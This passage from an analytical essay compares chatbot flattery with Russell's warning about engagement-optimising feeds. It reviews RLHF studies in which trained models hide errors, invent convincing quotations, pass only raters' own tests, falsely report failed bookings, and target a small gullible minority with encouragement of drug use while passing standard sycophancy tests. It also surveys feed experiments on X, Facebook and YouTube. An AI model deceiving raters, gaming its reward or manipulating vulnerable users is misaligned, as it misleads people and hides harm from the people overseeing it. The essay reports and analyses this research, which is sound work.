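A made-up example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6 to the user, a failure with a visible error −2, a failure with a hidden error −4 because the user finds out later, and not trying 0. An honest attempt is then worth 2 on average, and an attempt that hides errors is worth 1. But a trusting rater who sees a silent log thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure, and so values the log at −0.4. To this rater, attempts that hide errors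 look worth (6 − 0.4)/2 = 2.8, more than the honest 2, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors. The honest policy wins only if the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above 50 per cent. Lang and colleagues trained an agent on their own version of this example with a simulated rater, and the agent switched from hiding errors to installing honestly at exactly the predicted level of suspicion.

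By their main theorem, such failures are unavoidable whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best, provided that what the rater sees depends only on what happened and not on chance. How good a policy looks equals how good it is, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. The policy that RLHF finds looks better than the truly best one but is worse, so either its average overestimate is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its average underestimate is lower, which is overjustification.

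The rater in this model has fixed preferences, no vanity and no changing moods, and makes reasonable choices given their beliefs. Lang and colleagues call these assumptions optimistic. Deception still appears, so flattery's effect on people's feelings can't fully explain misleading answers. They note the same limitation in feeds, where people can't react to posts they are never shown.

### What training did to real raters

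Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the same worry on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had them judge whether models' results on two kinds of task were correct, both before and after the models were trained with RLHF.

In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five people hired online, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgements and did not tell participants which model had produced each argument or program.

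The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. They based one reward model on general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots, and the other on people's judgements of arguments in this task. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests.

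| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the raters ended up wrong more often than chance. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain their errors. The result didn't come from a few gullible people either, since between 71 and 90 per cent of the raters, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after training.

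The trained question-answering model still invented evidence, but more convincingly. For one question about academic publishing, it made up a quotation full of statistics, and a rater cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. Its arguments for wrong answers also became more consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so raters relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, a trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27 per cent of the problem's full set. An untrained model's program passed 58 per cent of the full set but typically failed the rater's first test.

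As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models improved at the tasks and, when wrong, misled people far less often, so the problem came from what the reward measured and not from reinforcement learning itself.

The programming result is weaker evidence about human approval than the other two. The researchers modelled the reward on how their raters behaved, and a model rewarded for passing two easy tests will predictably learn to pass easy tests. The question-answering result with general preferences is harder to dismiss, because training on thousands of ordinary comparisons from a public website made a model better at misleading strangers. But nobody in this experiment gave the model an opinion to flatter or a poem to praise. The experiment shows that optimising for approval can change what raters believe about an answer, but it didn't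 test whether such optimisation changes what they want.

### Training on users' thumbs-ups

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* studies a setup closer to Russell's feed, because its chatbots learn from users instead of paid raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. They generated conversations between the model and simulated users, collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each, trained the model on the ratings, and repeated the process several times. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from single ratings, whereas standard RLHF needs comparisons. The simulated users were also language models, mostly another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

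The conversations were of four kinds, with about 128,000 different openings between them.

| Conversation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a "therapist" | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs or stealing | To encourage it, sometimes with advice on how to do it |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim the booking had worked, ignore the error or talk the user out of the trip |
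| Deciding whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking | A good experience after going ahead | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Asking about politics | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The model behaved well at the start, apart from some of its advice on risky choices, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, including the version with 27 billion parameters.

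Some of these conversations resemble Russell's feed more than others. In the therapy and political conversations, the user already has the wish or the opinion, and the chatbot gains by going along with it in a single reply. That is closer to a feed that shows people what they already like. In the booking conversations, the chatbot gains from a false belief, much like Lang and colleagues' software installer. Only the conversations about risky choices follow Russell's mechanism, in two steps. The chatbot gets the user to do something they might not have done, which then improves a later rating. But the researchers call this set-up unrealistic, because they wrote it so that users who took the harmful step enjoyed the result.

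### The two per cent

In the first round of experiments every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is implausible for the therapy conversations because many people would thank a therapist for telling them something difficult. So Williams and colleagues divided the users into two groups. One group rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful plans, and the other rewarded good advice. The prompt included a short description of each user, which implied that those in the first group were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that those in the second made their own decisions.

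Even when only 2 per cent of users belonged to the first group, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans and to give everyone else appropriate advice. In a talk about the experiments, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) illustrated these rare conversations with a user called Pedro, whose entry in the chatbot's memory mentions a methamphetamine addiction. The effect also appeared when the descriptions differed in ways that did not involve the word "gullible" or anything like it.

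A rough calculation shows why targeting scores higher. Suppose 98% of users like good advice, 2% like encouragement, and each user gives one point for the kind of answer they like and nothing otherwise. A chatbot averages 0.98 points per conversation if it gives everyone good advice, 0.02 if it gives everyone encouragement, and a full point if it tells the two groups apart. Training still produced this targeted behavior, even though it gains only 0.02 points over giving everyone good advice.

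This makes the problem hard to notice. The researchers ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the trained models and often found no change from the original, even for models trained entirely on users who rewarded bad behaviour. The therapy chatbot trained with 2 per cent of such users showed no difference at all. Tests made up of ordinary questions from ordinary users will not reach the conversations in which the chatbot behaves badly.

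One of the two remedies the researchers tried was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the total. But it did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

The other remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer set of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, and no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but the borderline ones it let through were enough to teach the chatbot to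 behave badly. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The filter was much worse at catching that.

When the researchers let the trained therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers compare this with motivated reasoning in people. They caution that a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer, so it is poor evidence of any intention to manipulate.

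### Would real users do the same?

An obvious objection to these experiments is that no people took part. Williams and colleagues told their simulated users what to reward, so the results can't show how many real people would give a thumbs-up to encouragement to take drugs, only what training does if some would. The simulated feeds had the same limitation, because the researchers also specified the psychology that made influencing users rewarding. Training against a simulated user may also fit the chatbot to quirks of the simulator that no person shares, and the simulator here was often a copy of the model being trained.

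Williams and colleagues reply that repeatedly collecting ratings from real people would be very expensive, and that exposing people to such conversations might be unethical. They also argue that their conclusion needs only a small minority of users to reward bad behaviour, which the 2 per cent result supports. This is a good answer to the objection that most people are too sensible to do that, but a weaker answer to the worry about noise. Simulated users in the minority reward harmful encouragement far more consistently than a real person in distress would, and a weak, irregular signal from a few people is harder to learn from.

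They also cite Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people. That study does show that models trained with RLHF can easily mislead human raters, but the tasks were reading comprehension and code, and a wrong judgement cost the raters at most $8 in pay. This is weak evidence that a chatbot would encourage an addict.

Evidence from chatbots in real use points the same way, but is milder. Meta's chatbot grew bubblier when trained on users' heart reactions, and GPT-4o became too eager to please after an update that, among other changes, rewarded thumbs-ups. Meta and OpenAI both combined users' reactions with other rewards, which Williams and colleagues did not do in their main experiments. This may be one reason the real results were less extreme.

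The kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found is harder with paid raters. A model in standard RLHF has no information about the contractor who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most contractors share, such as the trust in statistics that Wen and colleagues observed. Users, by contrast, describe their problems, state their opinions and come back the next day, and many chatbots store information about them. A chatbot trained on its users' ratings can therefore learn which approach works on which person, as a feed does from a history of clicks.

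## The case that flattery is a different failure

Knowing which approach works on a person is different from changing that person. A salesman who talks football with one customer and gardening with the next adapts to each customer without changing their hobbies. If flattery works the same way, the chatbot adapts to the user, whereas in the failure Russell described the system changes the user. The two failures may also differ in the time horizon training requires, where the behaviour comes from and who is responsible for it.

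### Which side moves

A flattering chatbot fits its answer to the user, whereas the feed Russell warns about moves the user towards what it can serve. If a thousand people with different opinions about a new tax consult a flattering chatbot, it gives them different answers, and they may keep the opinions they already had. In the 2022 simulation that Russell co-wrote, by contrast, the long-horizon feed made its users' tastes more alike.

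This argument is a reconstruction from existing definitions. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreement with a false view that the user already holds. Carroll and colleagues say an influence incentive requires a change in how the user's state of mind develops over time. Suppose a user has a false belief that he would keep whatever the chatbot told him, and he rates agreement at 10 and correction at 2. The best policy is to agree with him, which leaves his state of mind as it would have been without the chatbot. This agreement is sycophancy under Shapira and colleagues' definition, but it doesn't meet Carroll and colleagues' requirement for influence.

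This argument assumes that he would have gone on believing it anyway. Without the chatbot, he might have asked a friend and learned the truth, in which case the chatbot's agreement affects his later beliefs by keeping him from changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". One of their examples is Charlie, whose therapy chatbot maximises long-term reward as judged by a model of his initial preferences. If Charlie at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Lock-in fits Russell's warning even though it looks like the opposite of what he feared, because the feed he describes benefits from predictable users, and people are predictable if they never change their minds.

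Flattery also differs from Russell's case when paid contractors do the rating. Carroll and colleagues point out that training then creates an incentive to influence the contractor, who may not be part of the conversation. In Russell's argument, the feed changes the same person whose later clicks it collects. A contractor who reads warm praise for a stranger's poem has no reason to feel flattered, and must prefer the warm answer for some other reason, such as its politeness.

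### What a longer horizon does

Ordinary RLHF scores one answer, or at most one conversation. If a compliment today makes someone more dependent on the chatbot in three weeks, and so more generous with thumbs-ups, that later approval doesn't count towards the compliment's score. Krueger and colleagues, and the 2023 paper *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, argued for keeping systems' time horizons short for this kind of reason. The horizon argument applies their point to flattery. The feed Russell describes depends on a later reward that ordinary RLHF doesn't count.

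Carroll and colleagues reply that horizon affects influence in three ways, not all in the same direction. One is that a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If turning someone into a conspiracy theorist takes twenty exchanges, a system that trains on ten never reaches the end of the process, so it can't learn that completing it is rewarded.

A longer horizon can also make influence more worthwhile, as it did with Bob, because the system has more time to recover the approval it gives up at first. The paper's theorem says when a long enough horizon must outweigh this "opportunity cost". It concerns a person who starts in state of mind θ_A and moves to θ_B only if the system takes a particular action. The change is permanent and nothing happens by chance. The average reward per step of a policy π, starting from situation s and state of mind θ, is

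$$\bar r(\pi, s, \theta) = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h}\, U_{\text{real-time}}(h \text{ steps of } \pi \text{ from } s, \theta)$$

Let s₀ be the starting situation, s′ the situation just after the change, and Π_A the set of policies that never cause the change. If some policy π satisfies

$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_B) \;-\; \max_{\pi_A \in \Pi_A} \bar r(\pi_A, s_0, \theta_A) \;>\; \epsilon$$

for some positive ε, then the real-time objective creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. The proof relies on the fact that bringing about the change takes a fixed number of steps and costs a fixed amount. After that, the system gains more than ε per step over the best policy that leaves the person alone, so its lead eventually exceeds any fixed cost.

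The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be for any real system, and it requires a gain that lasts indefinitely, so it doesn't cover a user whose new taste fades after a month. So far, the reply supports the case against the comparison, because a system that scores single answers has no long horizon in which to make up the loss.

With clickbait, by contrast, one-step training causes the harm and a longer horizon removes it. Suppose a trusting user gives 10 points to a misleading headline and 8 to a real news story, but becomes disillusioned after seeing the headline and gives only 3 points to whatever comes next. (The numbers are invented; the example is from Carroll and colleagues.) A system with a one-step horizon shows the headline, because it earns more points than the news. A system with a two-step horizon plans to show news first and the headline second, which earns 18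 points, while showing the headline first earns only 13. If it makes a new two-step plan after every item, it postpones the headline each time and shows only news.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that its test succeeded. But they warn that a horizon long enough for a system to learn that clickbait drives people away may also be long enough for it to discover addictive patterns of use.

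Much flattery resembles clickbait more than it resembles Russell's feed. Users give the compliment a thumbs-up at once, and any harm comes later, such as when a publisher rejects the manuscript the chatbot praised. OpenAI's explanation that it gave too much weight to short-term feedback in the GPT-4o update fits this pattern. But readers recognize clickbait when they open the story and find nothing in it, whereas someone who receives agreeable bad advice may never find out that it was bad. *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes a report on an experiment whose participants rated sycophantic answers as more trustworthy than balanced ones, couldn't tell the two apart, and said they were more likely to return to the flattering chatbot. If people do return, using a longer horizon will increase the reward for flattery.

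The horizon argument also assumes that a system's horizon can be inferred from its training method, which Carroll and colleagues dispute. Suppose a company trains a model Q(s, a) to predict a long-term result, such as how long a user will stay in the session, from the user's history s and a candidate item a. The system always shows the item with the highest Q, and the company retrains the model on data about what happens next. Each choice looks short-sighted, but Q already accounts for the future because how long the user stays depends on everything the system will show later. Choosing the item with the highest Q improves the policy, and retraining estimates how well the new policy does. Repeating these two steps is a standard way to find the best long-horizon policy.

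In practice, the predictions contain errors and users change for other reasons, so real systems may fall well short of that result. Still, if a developer repeatedly retrained a chatbot on predicted return visits, it could end up optimizing for outcomes weeks away, even though each update scored a single answer.

### Agreement before human feedback

If models already agree with people before anyone has rated their answers, a reward based on people's reactions can't be where flattery starts.

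Early results conflicted. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large base models, which have only learned to continue text, already agreed with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. The blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's base models and reported the opposite in *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023). Two of the models, davinci and davinci-002, sided with the user 53.7 and 53.5 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

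More recent researchers can test every stage of training, because some developers publish intermediate versions of their models. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, took three such families through three tests:

- In the *rebuttal* test, the model answers a maths or medical question and the user then objects, with increasingly elaborate arguments. The score counts how often the model abandons a correct answer.
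- In the *opinion* test, users describe themselves and their beliefs, then ask the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language research. The score counts how often it takes the user's side.
- In the *advice* test, people describe personal problems or make claims that rest on doubtful assumptions. The score counts how often the reply comforts them, avoids direct guidance or accepts their premise.

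The table gives each score in per cent. "Imitation" means training on example answers, and "preference" means training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Test | Model | Base | After imitation | After preference | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttal | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
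| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After imitation, every model already had at least 92 per cent of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The big rise on the advice test came from imitation. OLMo's score on the opinion test rose from 81.8 to 93.5 after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can check.

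Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each model's internal activity that they could push the model along to make it more or less sycophantic. They measured how strongly each training dataset activated that direction. For each model, the four datasets that activated it most strongly were all imitation datasets. The researchers describe this as suggestive, not as proof of cause.

Yao and colleagues argue that the usual measure, how often an answer changes, confuses how hard a suggestion pushes with how firmly the model held its answer. They tested 13 versions of models from five lineages on multiple-choice questions, and compared the model's preferred answer â with a suggested answer x:

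$$\text{gap} = \log p(\hat a) - \log p(x), \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

The suggestion changes the model's answer only if the push is at least as large as the initial gap. For example, a model might give its own answer a probability of 60 per cent and the suggested one 20 per cent, a gap of 1.10. If "I think the answer is B" changes these to 35 and 45 per cent, the push is 1.35 and the answer flips. A model that began at 90 and 2 per cent has a gap of 3.81, so the same push shifts its probabilities but doesn't change its answer.

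Measured this way, agreement separated into two behaviours. Every base model deferred to a claim in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. That makes sense for a program that predicts human writing, in which professors usually turn out to be right. But when the user objected after the model had answered ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right"), base models largely kept their answers, while every later version changed its answer more often than its base did. When the objection named another answer, most of the later versions abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. The base models that Yang and colleagues tested dropped correct answers more readily, perhaps because the objections in their test came with arguments and citations.

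Models also conform when there is no user to please. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, gave models questions they could answer correctly, along with arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer. Across four model families and three versions of the test, base models adopted the wrong answer at least as often as the finished models built from them in 10 of 12 comparisons. In one version, the Qwen base model did so on 92.0 per cent of questions and the finished model on 37.9 per cent. This shows that models can conform without training on human feedback, and that later training can reduce conformity, but the study didn't test praise or flattery.

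*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work that traced the effect of a suggested answer through the pretraining of an earlier OLMo model. The effect appeared within the first few billion tokens, long before anyone could have rated an answer.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that human approval creates flattery from nothing, but weaker evidence against the claim that approval increases it. Shapira and colleagues prove that preference training amplifies agreement when agreeing answers are already over-represented among the base model's high-reward answers. Imitation may also pass on the influence of human approval indirectly, if the example answers come from chatbots that people have already rated. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found a similar effect in preference training, where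 models picked up agreement from the models that had written the answers, even though the data looked neutral.

The models in these studies are also small, mostly 3 to 9 billion parameters, and their developers may have trained them differently from commercial chatbots. But to the extent that flattery comes from imitation, it is closer to Russell's 2023 warning that language models pick up human aims from human writing than to the argument about feeds.

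### Schneier's design decision

Schneier attributes chatbots' sycophancy to "a design decision by the companies", which they make for profit, rather than to the training method or anything else about generative AI.

The evidence from base models counts against the first half of this, at least if sycophancy includes deferring to any claim in the prompt. Yang and colleagues give some support to the second half. They argue that blaming preference training shifts responsibility to users, although developers choose the training data and benefit when flattery keeps people engaged. But profit can't be a necessary cause, because OLMo and Tülu come from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, and the finished versions of both took the user's side on 93.5 per cent of the opinion questions.

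Schneier seems to contradict Russell, who said that nobody at the company intends the feed to push people to extremes. But a company that tests several versions of a product and keeps the most popular is also learning from people's reactions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the GPT-4o update seemed slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users responded well in comparison tests. This is the feedback loop Russell described, except that managers make some of the choices the algorithm makes in a feed. Schneier also compares chatbots with social media and fears that governments will fail to regulate them too, so his argument is poor support for treating flattery as a different problem.

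The two accounts do differ about the remedy, since Russell proposes a different kind of machine and Schneier wants regulation. If Schneier is right about the incentives, inventing a machine that doesn't flatter won't be enough, because a company has little reason to use it if a flattering one earns more.

### Observations that would separate them

One useful experiment would be to retrain the system to maximize reward over a longer period. Flattery that works like clickbait should become rarer, and the kind of influence Russell described should become more common. An increase in flattery would be hard to interpret, because flattery that users never notice would also receive more reward over a longer period.

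A more direct test is whether the trained system gives up approval now to gain more later. In a simulation, researchers can compare the approval each reply earned with the highest approval that any available reply would have earned at that turn. A pure flatterer always earns the maximum. Kasirzadeh and Evans's feed did not, since it spent part of each session with a left-wing or right-wing user showing articles that the user rarely clicked on.

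Giving up approval doesn't show that a system changes people, though. A chatbot that asks a clarifying question may lose a thumbs-up now and earn one later with a better answer, without affecting what the user wants. To test for this, researchers could replace the simulated user halfway through with a copy of that user as they were at the start, while the chatbot keeps everything it has learned about them. Approval would stay high if the chatbot had gained from information, and fall if it had gained by changing the user. With real people, a comparison group that had never used the chatbot could rate the same later answers.

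## Whether feeds have changed their users

Social media researchers already commonly use comparison groups, giving some people a different feed from everyone else's and surveying both groups. Russell's argument depends on three claims: feeds change what people see, what people see changes what they think or want, and those changes make them easier to predict. There is strong evidence that feeds change what people see, mixed evidence that they change opinions, and almost no evidence on whether they make people more predictable.

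### Seven weeks on X

The best evidence that a working feed changes opinions comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid active American users of X to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. They used either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. The researchers worked without X's cooperation, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

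Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24 per cent used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
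|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritises Republican issues, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome, but switching it off had no significant effects. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. This result is based on the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, and the shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans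 and independents.

Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with, or on how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other (affective polarisation).

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for some participants. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts 3 per cent more likely. Posts from news organisations were 58 per cent less likely to appear, and posts from political activists 27 per cent more likely.

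People who switched to the algorithm also began following more conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Gauthier and colleagues think switching the algorithm off had no effect because people still followed the accounts it had led them to.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Those who switched it off had already been using it, and those who switched it on had earlier chosen to avoid it. The two groups may differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they like to control what they see.

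The study shows that a feed can change opinions, but the change doesn't look much like the one Russell described. A feed that made people predictable by driving them to extremes should move left-wing users left as well as right-wing users right, but on X, Democrats' views hardly moved. According to the study, the effects also depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, which have no role in Russell's argument.

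### Feeds without the algorithm

Earlier experiments at Meta had found no effect on attitudes. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to chronological feeds around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. After three months, their political knowledge and polarisation did not differ significantly from those of users who had kept the algorithmic feed.

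Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, adjusted Facebook's algorithm to show less content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Among 23,377 users, the share of such content in the treated group's feeds fell to 36 per cent over three months, compared with 54 per cent in the control group. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably. The treated users also saw slightly more content from the other side and became no more polarised, which counts against the assumption in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation that seeing opposing views hardens people's own.

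These results conflict with the X study less than they seem to. Both Meta experiments altered the feeds of people who already used the algorithm, so they are comparable to the "switched off" column of the table, where the X study found no effect either. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which is about the size of the overall shift on X, but they could have missed a slightly smaller effect. Political posts also made up about 7 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw, compared with nearly half of the posts in the X study.

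### Twenty-three minutes of video

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. Some participants saw two recommendations from each side of the issue, while others saw three that matched the side of the video they had just watched.

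The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. The only significant effects of the slant on policy views, both in the same experiment, were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos, and it made no detectable difference whether the series became more extreme or stayed at one level.

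Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, so the experiments are good evidence against large, immediate effects but say little about small effects that accumulate. Suppose one session a day moves a viewer by 0.005 on the scale, well below the 0.02 to 0.04 that the researchers could reliably detect. If a fraction d of the accumulated shift fades before the next session, the shift eventually levels off at

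$$\frac{0.005}{d}$$

If half of it fades each day, the total never exceeds 0.01, which is too small to worry about. If only 5 per cent fades each day, the total approaches 0.10, a tenth of the scale, and covers most of that distance in two months. We can't distinguish these cases from a single session.

A small average shift can also mean that a few people changed a lot. If one viewer in a hundred moved by half the scale and the rest didn't move, the average shift would again be 0.005. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and say they could not have recruited many more people for such long sessions.

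The experiments also drew their recommendations from a fixed network of videos and didn't adapt them to each person's history, so they tested whether slanted recommendations persuade people, but not whether a feed learns to persuade them.

### Automated viewers

Researchers can use bots to test what a real feed recommends over longer periods. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) took the viewing histories of real Americans and had four bots watch the same 60 videos from one person's history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that person's history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, for example by always playing the video marked "up next".

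On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The gap was widest for people who watched the most far-right content, and it stayed the same throughout the session. In another test, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right videos had essentially disappeared from their sidebar recommendations after about 30 videos, but stayed on the homepage longer. This suggests that the system responds to its users' choices more than it shapes them.

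However, these tests can show only what a feed offers, because a bot has no opinions to change. The comparison also treats the real person's choices as their own taste, which earlier recommendations may have helped form. YouTube changed its algorithm substantially in 2019, before the researchers collected any of these histories.

Other audits have found that platforms lean in different political directions. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 bots to reach the conclusion in its title, while *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found a skew towards Republican videos. These differences are hard to explain by a general rule that extreme users are easier to predict.

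### Feeds with less hostility

Some recent experiments re-rank an algorithm's output instead of switching the algorithm on or off. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. The extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others.

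Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts rated it 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with less hostile feeds also spent less time on X and gave fewer likes.

Rewarding a feed for time or likes would therefore favor hostile posts, which make people more hostile. But these posts get the extra attention at once, so they increase the feed's reward even if readers' feelings stay the same. The hostility could be a side effect of optimizing for the next click, like the side effect in the 2022 simulation that Russell co-wrote.

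In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues report a much longer test. Stray works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded. A browser extension changed desktop users' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The 9,386 participants either kept their ordinary feeds or got one of five alternatives. Changes included promoting constructive posts and adding reliable news.

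Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, roughly as much as it has widened every two and a half years in the United States. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The effects might be larger if the alternatives also covered phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

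Time spent on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but on X it rose by 0.32 minutes. If X's own ranking had already maximised the time these users spent there, changing it could not have increased that time. Russell's argument assumes a system that is very good at maximising its reward, but at least one large feed missed some easy gains, if it was meant to maximise time.

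### Are users easier to predict?

None of these experiments measured whether users had become more predictable. A rising click rate alone wouldn't show that they had. Suppose someone clicks on 80 per cent of football stories and 20 per cent of cookery stories. A new feed that chooses between them at random gets a click half the time. Once it learns the person's taste and shows only football, it gets a click 80 per cent of the time, although the person hasn't changed.

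*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports on a short-video platform that ran a campaign of sleep reminders to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75 per cent, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. The researchers suggest that the campaign exposed users to content the algorithm wouldn't otherwise have shown them, and that the algorithm changed its recommendations because this content was popular. A lasting change in behaviour can therefore come from the algorithm learning more about its users.

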